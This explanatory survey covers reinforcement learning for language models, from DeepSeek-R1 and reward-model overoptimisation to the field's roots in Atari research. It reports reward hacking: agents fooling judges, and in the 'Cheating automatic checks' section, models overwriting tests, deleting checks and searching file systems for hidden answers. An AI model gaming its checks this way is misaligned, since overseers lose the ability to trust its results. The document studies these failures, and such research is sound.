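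*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known example. DeepSeek took a pretrained model, skipped the usual imitation stage, and trained it with GRPO on mathematics, programming and logic. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning between the prescribed markers. DeepSeek did not reward any particular way of reasoning. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised this to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score. The answers also grew longer during training, as the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

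As in the Atari games, a program calculated the reward, but here it came even more rarely, once after thousands of tokens. However, this model already solved about one competition problem in six, whereas a DQN agent in Montezuma's Revenge began with no successes. Many groups of 16 answers would therefore have contained both right and wrong ones to learn from.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. Like DeepSeek's check of final answers, ROUGE was computed by a program, and optimising it had worked poorly. But ROUGE only tends to rise with quality, whereas a matching final answer is most of what one wants from a mathematics problem.

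The policy was also much less restrained than in earlier work. The drift penalty had a coefficient of 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how fast the policy changed, but not how much it could change in total. Presumably this was safe because a program that checks answers doesn't become less accurate when the policy writes in an unfamiliar way. In a later model's first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek set PPO's clip range, usually 0.2, to 10, so an answer had to become 11 times as likely before clipping took effect.

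### Mixing the two kinds of reward

The first model, R1-Zero, reasoned well but was unpleasant to read. It switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument, and it was weak at writing and general questions, which its rewards had never covered. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in several stages. It first trained the model to imitate a few thousand readable examples. Reinforcement learning followed, with an added reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the model slightly less accurate but easier to follow. Next came more imitation, on a mixture of reasoning and other tasks, and a final round of reinforcement learning with all the rewards together:

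$$\text{reward} = \text{reasoning} + \text{general} + \text{language}$$

Programs computed the first and last terms, and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety supplied the middle one. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, using a comparison loss like the one in earlier RLHF, but with another language model, DeepSeek-V3, as the judge. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled because such judges can favour a position. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner, and kept preferred and rejected answers about equally long to guard against the length bias that Stiennon and colleagues had found. It trained the safety model on 106,000 individual answers, each marked safe or unsafe.

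The helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the safety reward model scored the whole output. DeepSeek relied mainly on the program's rewards and used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because the policy began to exploit them if it trained on them for longer.

Some developers leave preferences out of reinforcement learning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the software company JetBrains that learned first from examples and then only from program-checked rewards, using a variant of GRPO. A program could definitively check the response to every prompt in the training set, so the developers saw no reason to add a reward model whose errors might obscure the useful signal. They trained two versions this way, one that answers directly and one that reasons first,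 and gave the second harder mathematics problems.

That choice suits a model whose tasks all have checkable answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible but acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly isn't checkable. Learned reward models remain useful for open-ended tasks, even though they require extra computation and the policy may exploit their weaknesses.

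A method between the two splits a vague judgement into many small ones. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls the resulting rewards "semi-verifiable". Each prompt has a list of weighted criteria, and a language model checks whether the answer meets each one. Suppose a medical answer should recommend seeing a doctor (weight 5) and ask about other medicines (weight 3), and should not state a dose (weight −4). An answer that recommends a doctor but also states a dose earns (5 − 4)/(5 + 3) = 0.125. One that meets both positive criteria and doesn't state a dose earns 1. The judge can still be wrong on any criterion, so the paper compares the judge used in training with a more trusted one and tests how far their agreement predicts the quality of the trained policy. It concludes that a cheap judge is good enough, although the experiments don't identify which kinds of error do the most damage.

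## How agents exploit a learned reward

DeepSeek limited its use of preference rewards because the policy learned to exploit them, as Atari agents had done with rewards learned from comparisons. A reward model is accurate only for behaviour similar to what the judges compared. Training moves the agent away from that behaviour and towards whatever the model scores highly. Some of this new behaviour is good, but the model also overrates some bad behaviour because no judge has seen it yet.

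### Why high scores collect errors

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, in which a program draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that true quality varies between answers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same spread. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true quality $X$ of an answer whose score, including the error $Z$, is $c$. When both are normally distributed with mean zero, it is

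$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When the errors in a learned reward have the same spread as the true values, half of a high score is error, on average. The best of 10 answers scores 2.2 on average but has a true value of 1.1, while the best of 1,000 scores 4.6 but has a true value of 2.3. Choosing from more answers selects larger errors but also better answers, so errors of this kind never make further selection harmful.

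Errors cause harm only when they are much larger for unusual answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 also has a flaw that was absent from the model's training data. That answer's true quality is −2, but the model scores it 8.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one has the flaw | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
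| 100 | 10% | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.7 | −0.4 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 8.0 | −2.0 |

The score keeps rising, but the true quality rises at first and then collapses. A researcher who checked the model on 100 random answers would have a 90% chance of missing the flaw.

DQN overestimates action values for a similar reason. But when a DQN agent picks an overrated action, it receives the game's real rewards, which pull the estimate back down. An agent trained on a fixed reward model receives the mistaken reward every time.

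### Endless volleys and an empty gripper

In a 2017 ablation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any. It played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The labels were synthetic, so judging mistakes can't explain this. The researchers' explanation is that the agent encountered different situations as it learned, and the early comparisons had captured only part of the true reward. A random player loses nearly every point at Pong, so the early clips probably showed many lost balls and almost no points won.

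According to OpenAI, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead held its gripper in front of it, in the camera's line of sight, which looked like a grasp on video. The reward model may have been accurate, because it predicted that people would approve and they did. More comparisons of the same videos would have reinforced the judges' mistake. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

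### Learned and true rewards in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues set out to separate the possible causes of a low game score. The reward model may have failed to fit the judges' answers, or the agent may have failed to maximise the learned reward. If the judges were human, they may also have pressed the wrong key or wanted something other than a high score.

To check how well the learned reward fit the true reward, they summed each over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps and plotted the two sums against each other. A perfect reward model would put every point on a straight line. With synthetic labels, the two rewards matched reasonably well in most games, especially over the longer stretches, so a poor fit was not the usual reason for a low score. In Q\*bert, the model trained on human answers could not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two in a short clip, but this hardly mattered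 over 1,000 steps.

In three games, the reward learned from human judgements did not match the game score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges marked down deaths, which cost no points, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. The judges also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. They may have meant to encourage exploration, but their preference created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour.

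Whether these are errors depends on the goal. The score was only a stand-in for what people want, and a judge may reasonably dislike deaths. But no judge who values hitting the ball would want the agent to miss it on purpose, so the Pong and Breakout agents were exploiting the learned reward even by the judges' own standard.

The clearest test of exploitation used frozen reward models. For each of the nine games, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run with all 6,800 comparisons, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was trained alongside them. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

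These reward models had already trained successful agents. Presumably the comparisons had corrected the models only where the first agent went, and the new agent took another route. Ibarz and colleagues also point to imprecise timing of rewards. For example, if a model gives some reward on the screens just before a treasure, an agent can linger there and collect that reward repeatedly without taking the treasure.

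When the reward model kept learning, the agent's score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially if the labels contained mistakes. The score recovered after the judge saw the bad behaviour in new comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the comparisons had stopped.

### A reward model in place of the human

In the Atari experiments, researchers could detect exploitation by checking the game score. Text has no such score, and human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-weight reward model from the InstructGPT work, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher, much as a program had labelled Atari clips. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3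 million to 3 billion weights, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

They described the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold score followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning with PPO:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

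Each curve has its own α and β. α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gain disappears. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at 1.0 when the program chose from about 150 answers and fall to 0.75 when it chose from 22,000. The gain falls to zero at four times the peak's divergence on the best-of-n curve, and at 7.4 times on the reinforcement learning curve.

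Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then found that it still held for samples of up to 60,000. This makes it more credible than a formula chosen after seeing all the results. The second formula is less secure because its slope is infinite at the start, where they say it probably fails.

They attribute the loss of α mainly to ordinary noise, as in the first part of the example above, and the downturn to answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy five times as large gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

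In one example from the experiments, the best-scoring answer to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" changed with the number of samples. The proxy in this example had 12 million weights.

| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
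| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Individual questions don't follow the average curve closely. The last row also shows a weakness in the set-up, because the gold model mistakenly prefers a pothole to a sponge. Gao and colleagues could measure how far a proxy departs from its labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people want. They give the gripper as an example of this second gap.

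Practitioners see the same pattern with human labels. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from an online course, describes training runs that look healthy because the reward keeps climbing, while separate evaluations of the model peak and then decline. The answers become wordy and confident without becoming more helpful. The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

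Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

In their model, as in the first part of the example above, a program uses noisy comparisons to choose among options whose quality is normally distributed. The best of $n$ such draws grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \log n}$, which explains the logarithm and square root in the rule. They tested the rule with a 70-billion-weight gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. It fitted the results far better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ did, though for the smallest proxy it was barely distinguishable from $\log M$. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, it would rise by only 40%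 over that range.

### Fresh comparisons

The Atari results make new comparisons during training look like the best remedy, and Gao and colleagues' curve predicts how much they should help. If $k$ rounds of training each cover a distance of $d/k$ with a new reward model, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta d \log k$$

Each doubling of the number of rounds then adds the same amount, so each round adds less than the one before. The gain comes entirely from reducing the downturn, and the noise in α remains.

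In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied overoptimisation over four rounds of RLHF, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every design they tested.

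The best design pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the original model each time. Training on an equal-sized sample from all rounds did worse than pooling, so part of the benefit came from having more data. Christiano and colleagues had instead discarded old Atari comparisons, but they never restarted their agent. When Wolf and colleagues continued training an overoptimised policy with a better reward model, it often failed to recover, partly because its answers had stopped varying.

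All the labels in this experiment came from a judge that was consistent and, by definition, correct. When people provide the labels, they have to keep making new comparisons, and these correct the reward model only where people can recognise bad behaviour.

### Several reward models

Christiano and colleagues averaged three reward models, which should help if the models make different mistakes. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error to 45% of a single model's. If all five share half of the error's variance, the standard deviation falls only to 77%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 71%.

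In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models differ. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time. Their errors were therefore partly independent, and averaging the models helped. Reddit summaries picked with a single reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. Averaging five models that shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%.

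The policy still exploited the errors that all five reward models shared. Training an assistant to be helpful raised the share of its answers written as lists to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy instead made summaries shorter and led the policy to leave out numbers, since a vague sentence contains less that can be wrong.

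*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the number of unbiased reward models grows, the policy's true reward approaches the best achievable value, and the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that number. If the models share a bias, the policy approaches the one that maximizes the biased reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of language models judged another model's solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but late in training it still rose while the share of correct answers fell.

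### Less drift and better judges

The drift penalty lowers a language model's reward as the model moves away from its starting point, but it does not correct errors in the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early, since the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without it, although they warned that this might depend on their settings. Eisenstein and colleagues add that a policy should move away from its starting point when the improvement is real, but the penalty applies whether the policy is improving or exploiting the reward model. They still found the penalty a useful complement to better reward models.

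Stopping early requires knowing when quality peaks. The experiments used the gold score to find the peak, but in practice developers need a separate measure of quality that the policy has not trained on. Aouad and colleagues at least provide a rule for adjusting the limit: the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They tested it by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, without training a policy.

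The other remedies don't correct the judge's own errors. The white lines in the gripper scene do, as do the detailed instructions that Stiennon and colleagues gave their judges. The same approach works for automated judges. In *Gaia2* (2026), a language model checked an agent's actions during training. The agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and made it approve wrong results. Adding a check on the output's style stopped this. In both cases, though, the researchers had to notice the trick before they could fix it.

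### Cheating automatic checks

DeepSeek used program-checked rewards partly to keep its models from exploiting a learned reward. But software tests are a less complete check than comparison with a known answer, because they cover only some of the cases a program must handle.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded attempts from a set used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the code passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct repair in a case that the task description mentioned. Of the extra tests that language models wrote to catch such errors, 61.9% rejected the correct repair. Adding those tests without first running them on the correct repair would have penalized correct code.

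Models can also interfere with the check. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reviews reports of models trained with reinforcement learning that overwrote tests, deleted the lines that check results, or ended a program early so that it appeared to succeed. In its own experiments on reasoning tasks, models gamed the check less visibly, by producing outputs that satisfied the checking program without doing the reasoning the task was meant to require.

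Blocking the known ways to find a leaked answer doesn't stop models from looking for one. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading models unseen programming problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly all of them still looked for it, mostly on the hardest problems. They searched the project's history for the official repair, then its underlying storage, and then the rest of the file system for a newer copy or hidden tests. Gui argues, plausibly, that the models learned this in training environments where such searches worked, but the behaviour alone doesn't establish that.

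Training a model to hold good values first doesn't reliably prevent it from learning to cheat. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave a 20-billion-weight model this kind of "character training" and then rewarded it in coding environments where it could cheat. The model still learned to cheat, as shown by tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that only a cheating program can pass.

The newest models may cheat less. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports findings that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A German news item, *Reward-Hacking* (2026), describes a public tracker from the security company Gray Swan that compares how likely models are to cheat. A lower rate is good news, but it covers only the kinds of cheating testers can recognise.

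According to *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), researchers still lack a reliable way to measure reward exploitation at scale, and most studies look for it afterwards in records of what the model did. Roth and colleagues instead plant loopholes in text-based games, so that a program can detect each time a model uses one. This gives an exact count of how often models use the planted loopholes, but it misses any use of loopholes the designers don't know about.

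## How much preference-based training owes to the work on games

Much of the 2017 paper reads as an extension of the Atari work. Christiano and colleagues prepared the screens as Mnih and colleagues had in 2015 and, like them, started each game with a random number of idle steps (up to 30). They reused the 2015 network for the policy, trained it with an algorithm first tested on Atari, and chose the seven games from the 2013 paper. They drew on other research for learning from human feedback, writing that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues and that their way of asking for feedback closely followed Wilson and colleagues. They claimed that the scale was new.

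| Part | Atari agents, 2017 | Language models | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained from raw input | the 2015 DQN design | a transformer that takes in tokens | image recognition; machine translation |
| Learning algorithm | A2C | PPO, later RLOO and GRPO | REINFORCE (1992), improved on games and simulated robots |
| Q-learning, replay, target network | none | rare | Q-learning (1989) and replay (early 1990s); the 2015 DQN added the target network |
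| Known score, hidden from the agent | the game score | a large "gold" reward model | small ranking experiments, then robots and Atari |
| Preference formula | Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry | statistics (1952) |
| Reward learned from comparisons | yes | yes, or implied by the policy | preference learning on small tasks |
| Knowledge before training | none | pretraining on text | language modelling |
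| People | Christiano, Leike, Legg, Amodei | Christiano, Leike, Amodei, Schulman | DeepMind and OpenAI |

### What the games supplied

DQN's network mattered most to preference-based training in 2017, when its convolutional layers made it possible to learn from pixels, which earlier preference learners could not do. It mattered least afterwards, because language models use a different kind of network and share with DQN only the practice of letting a network learn its own features. That practice is older than DQN. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy* (2025) that the image-recognition network AlexNet "reoriented everyone" towards neural networks, and he placed the Atari work after that shift.

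The optimisers stayed in use longer. Ziegler and colleagues needed an optimiser that worked, and PPO had already done well on simulated robots and Atari when they applied it to text. Preference-based training seems to owe less to this work now that plain REINFORCE with a good baseline has matched PPO on pretrained models. Research on games and robots gave the field a dependable tool, but the principle behind PPO dates from 1992.

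The hidden score may be the most underrated thing that preference-based training took from the work on games. Researchers could use it to generate synthetic labels without human labelers and to check results objectively. Gao and colleagues did the same for text with their gold model. Akrour and Wilson had used programs as judges before the Atari work, and the simulated robots of 2017 also had known rewards. But the games were harder than the earlier tests, and their scoring rules came from people with no stake in the result.

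People also carried ideas between the two fields. Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, co-wrote both the 2015 DQN paper and the 2017 preference paper. John Schulman co-wrote the TRPO, PPO and InstructGPT papers. Two later critics also had links to the 2017 paper. Christiano and colleagues thanked Karpathy, who later criticised the focus on games, for reading a draft. They also cited a 2011 paper on training a prosthetic arm through human feedback, co-written by Richard Sutton, who later criticised learning from human judgement. A shared author is evidence that ideas could pass between two projects, but not of how much one influenced the other.

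### A much longer ancestry

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, start in 1662 with the advice in *The Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook, to weigh how good or bad an outcome is together with how probable it is. They then cover Jeremy Bentham's attempt to measure pleasure and pain, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average of some utility. Richard Bellman's equation and Q-learning follow. In this history, DQN is one of several successes in a line of work that runs through control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems.

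The genealogy is meant to find assumptions that RLHF inherited along with its methods. An engineer minimising a machine's energy use has a fixed goal, and a best solution exists. But a person's preferences can change, even during an afternoon of labelling, and different people want different things. Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF kept the optimisation methods of control without the conditions under which those methods had guarantees.

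The long history of these ideas does not fully explain how preference-based training came about. The Bradley–Terry formula was available for 65 years before anyone used it to train an Atari agent, so having the concept was not enough. Lambert and colleagues make an observation that supports this. Papers on RLHF seldom discuss inverse reinforcement learning, although inferring a reward from demonstrations is a closely related problem, and they attribute this to the engineering path by which a stable method emerged. If so, it mattered which laboratories did the work and what software they had, and in 2017 that software had been developed largely for games and simulated robots.

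They also observe that RLHF on language models involves little of what makes reinforcement learning difficult. When the discount factor is 1 and each complete answer counts as a single action, the task becomes a *contextual bandit*, a problem with one choice per situation and no later consequences. In Pong, by contrast, the agent's move affects which screens it sees next. Much of DQN's machinery for passing rewards back through time is unnecessary in a bandit problem.

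### Whether prior knowledge mattered more

Shunyu Yao, a researcher on language agents, argued in *The Second Half* (2025) that reinforcement learning researchers had their priorities backwards. He divides reinforcement learning into algorithms, environments and priors, meaning what the agent knows before it starts. Researchers spent decades on algorithms. OpenAI then focused on environments, building Gym, a standard interface to many games, and Universe, which tried to turn ordinary computer use into a game. Its agents mastered the video game Dota and controlled a robot hand, but what they learned in one domain did not transfer to another, and they came nowhere near using a computer. Pretraining on text supplied the missing priors. Yao wrote that with these priors and the ability to reason in words, the "RL algorithm might be the most trivial part".

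Karpathy, who worked on Universe, reached a similar verdict. He told Patel that the years of reinforcement learning on games were "all a bit of a misstep." He had doubted that games would lead to general intelligence and wanted an agent that could do an accountant's work, so his project had an agent operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The project failed because random clicking almost never earns a reward. He thinks computer-using agents have to start from a language model, as today's do.

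A controlled comparison supports them on the importance of the starting point. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports on versions of the same 7-billion-weight model that had different success rates before reinforcement learning. A version prepared with supervised training started at 28.8%, and the ordinary base model at 3.5%. The base model began to improve rapidly after a delay, but a version fine-tuned to have a weaker prior never did.

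DQN had the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues gave their Atari agents human demonstrations in 2018 for this reason, and the Go program AlphaGo had learned from human games before that, so Yao's claim that "no one paid any attention to priors" is too strong. But games researchers did lack a prior broad enough to serve for many tasks.

Yao's own early work also shows that pretraining was not sufficient. In 2019 he trained an agent built on GPT-2 to play text adventures. It needed millions of steps to improve at a single game, and the skill did not carry over to new ones. His explanation is that the agent could not think before acting. Yet adding thoughts to an agent's choices seems harmful, because no thought earns a reward directly. Yao compares thoughts to empty boxes. If one of two boxes holds a million dollars, a random pick is worth $500,000 on average, but if someone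 adds endless empty boxes, the average falls to zero. He thinks a pretrained model can use thoughts anyway because it has met similar ones so often in text, though he admits that he can't fully explain why this works.

Sutton, who developed much of the theory behind both value learning and policy gradients, rejects the idea that imitating people gives a model a good prior. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel suggested that such a prior lets a model get some answers right and learn from those. Sutton replied, "To be a prior for something, there has to be a real thing." In his view, a prior is a first guess at the truth, but a model that predicts what people would say has no goal, so there is nothing for the guess to be about. When Patel brought up models trained to solve olympiad problems, Sutton agreed that they can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considers mathematics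 a special case, closer to planning than to learning how the world behaves.

That concession weakens the argument considerably. Once a program checks the answers, they are objectively right or wrong, and the model's initial success rate measures how good its prior is. Sutton also argued from history that, although starting from human knowledge need not do harm, in practice researchers get attached to it and lose to methods that learn from experience alone. He called his psychological explanation speculation. The pattern may repeat, but experiments with pretrained models so far support Yao and Karpathy's view of where to start.

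But neither of them was assessing how much RLHF owes to the work on games. Karpathy was asking whether games were a good route to capable agents. Even if they were a poor route, the work on them produced useful optimisers and a place to test learned rewards.

### What learning from judgements gave up

David Silver, a co-author of both DQN papers, made a different complaint with Sutton in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They grant that agents trained in simulators never progressed to open-ended problems, and that training on human data offered a way around this. But they write that "something was lost in this transition", namely an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by self-play, found strategies that changed how people play. A model that learns from human ratings can't discover a strategy that its raters don't appreciate.

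According to Silver and Sutton, RLHF replaced value estimates with human experts, while knowledge from text reduced the need to explore and reasoning in human terms reduced the need for a model of the world. But InstructGPT was trained with PPO, which has a critic, so value estimates still played a supporting role. RLOO and GRPO later dropped the critic, so Silver and Sutton's description fits the practice of 2025 better than that of 2022.

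They mainly object to what they call prejudgement. An expert who rates a cake recipe is guessing how the cake will turn out, whereas someone who eats the cake can report how it tastes. They count the eater's report as *grounded* because it is evidence from the world, even though it comes from a person.

The Atari comparisons of 2017 were at least partly grounded in consequences, because the contractors judged events that they saw happen, such as a ship getting hit. But the clips were short, so a move whose benefit came a minute later would have looked pointless. Someone judging a language model's medical advice usually doesn't see its effect on a patient. Judging outputs before seeing their consequences therefore became the norm when the method moved to text, though comparisons don't require it.

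Training from human preferences is limited by what judges can recognise as good, which can exceed what humans can do themselves. Judges trained a robot to do a backflip, for example, though none of them could have controlled its body. This limit can still hold back performance, as it did in Breakout when a reward model learned to favour a demonstrator who never tunnelled behind the wall.

Silver and Sutton's proposed remedy resembles the 2017 design. A neural network would compute the reward from signals such as heart rate or exam results, and occasional user feedback would adjust it, so that a little human data could guide a lot of independent learning. They expect people to correct a bad reward gradually, before it does serious damage. In his reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes agrees with them about the kind of AI to expect but strongly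 disagrees that making it follow human commands or care about human welfare is straightforward. The Atari results give some support to each side. New comparisons repaired reward models that agents had exploited, but only where a judge could see the bad behaviour, and the damage was never permanent because the agent could start a new game.

### Whether value learning is coming back

Most developers left Q-learning behind. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) names PPO, GRPO and RLOO as the algorithms in practical use. Yet a language model is closer to a Q-network than it looks. Its last layer gives every possible next token a number, the *logit*, and the program turns the logits into probabilities. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, read those numbers as action values:

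$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}, \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\beta}$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with values of 2 and 1, and β is 1. Then $V$ is 2.31 and the model picks the first token with a probability of 73%. As β shrinks, $V$ approaches 2, the larger of the two values, and the rule turns into DQN's. β is the price of drifting from the reference model, and including it gives a "soft" Bellman equation:

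$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + V(s')$$

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, each reward function matches exactly one optimal $Q$ of this kind, so any language model is the optimal Q-function for some reward. Substituting the equation into the Bradley–Terry formula gives DPO's loss as a sum over tokens. The derivation relies on the next state always being the old text plus one token, and on both answers starting from the same prompt, so that $V$ at the start cancels.

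This explains why DPO, which learns from whole answers, can assign some credit to individual tokens, but it is little evidence that DPO derives from the work on games. The condition that some reward matches is weak, because that reward may be erratic and not one anyone wants. DPO also has no exploration and no target built from the network's own later estimates, which caused most of DQN's difficulties.

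Other researchers have tried to train language models with Bellman equations directly. One attraction is that Q-learning can reuse old answers, and generating new ones takes a lot of compute. One obstacle, according to *Q-SFT* (2024), is that estimating values is so unlike predicting the next token that such methods usually add new output layers, which start from random weights. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) identifies three reasons why DQN fits language models badly and changes the Bellman equation to deal with each.

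One problem with applying Q-learning to language models is memory, because training already holds the policy and the reference model, and a target network would be a third copy of a model with billions of weights. Another is that pretrained logits may be at the wrong level to serve as action values. Adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so pretraining doesn't determine their overall level, but action values depend on it. If every reward were zero, the model should stay as it is, yet a simple Q-learning loss would change it to correct the levels. Clavier and colleagues therefore learn only the difference from the reference model's logits, using a form of reward shaping that doesn't change which policy is optimal. The last problem is that a reward at the end of a 1,000-token answer would need about 1,000 one-step updates to reach the first token, so they sum the Bellman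 equation over many steps.

A related method, from Yuan and colleagues, adds it up over the entire answer and trains on the square of what is left over:

$$\left(V(s_1) - \frac{r}{\beta} + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

Li (2026), in *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, combined this loss with RLOO's comparison of each answer with the others in its group. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Within 16 attempts the model solved 84% of problems, compared with 74% after ordinary RLOO and 76% after imitation alone. Li also relabelled failures, an old idea from robotics. For example, an attempt that was supposed to reach 24 but reached 20 becomes a correct solution for a target of 20. This raised success on the first attempt from 56% to 64%.

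The gradient of the loss pushes every token in an answer by the same factor, which is the reward minus a penalty for drifting and a baseline. The method therefore doesn't quite turn one final reward into dense supervision for every token, as Li describes it. For fresh answers, this gradient is very nearly the policy gradient, though it is derived from value learning. Unlike the policy gradient, the equation should hold for any answer, whatever its source, so a program can also train on old or relabelled answers. The results come from one arithmetic game and were reported by Li, who proposed the combination. Value learning has returned as a research topic, partly as a new description of methods that people already used, but it has not displaced policy gradients in common practice.

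### Which alternatives the evidence can settle

Later experiments showed that preference-based training can work without several parts of its early setups. Ibarz and colleagues used a DQN variant instead of policy gradients on Atari. For pretrained language models, RLOO can replace PPO, and DPO removes both the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. The 2017 method could also have been demonstrated without Atari, since the same paper includes eight simulated robots and the backflip. Atari added evidence that a reward could be learned from pixels, by a network that also had to learn to recognize what was on the screen.

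These substitutions were all easier to find in hindsight because DPO and RLOO simplified a procedure that already worked. A part that researchers could remove by 2024 may still have been necessary in 2019.

The work on games probably brought preference-based training forward by some years, but nobody can say how many. The method's components had all been published, so someone might have tried human comparisons on GPT-2 without the Atari paper. However, Christiano and Amodei worked on both projects. No ablation can settle the question, because it depends on what a few people at two companies would have done.

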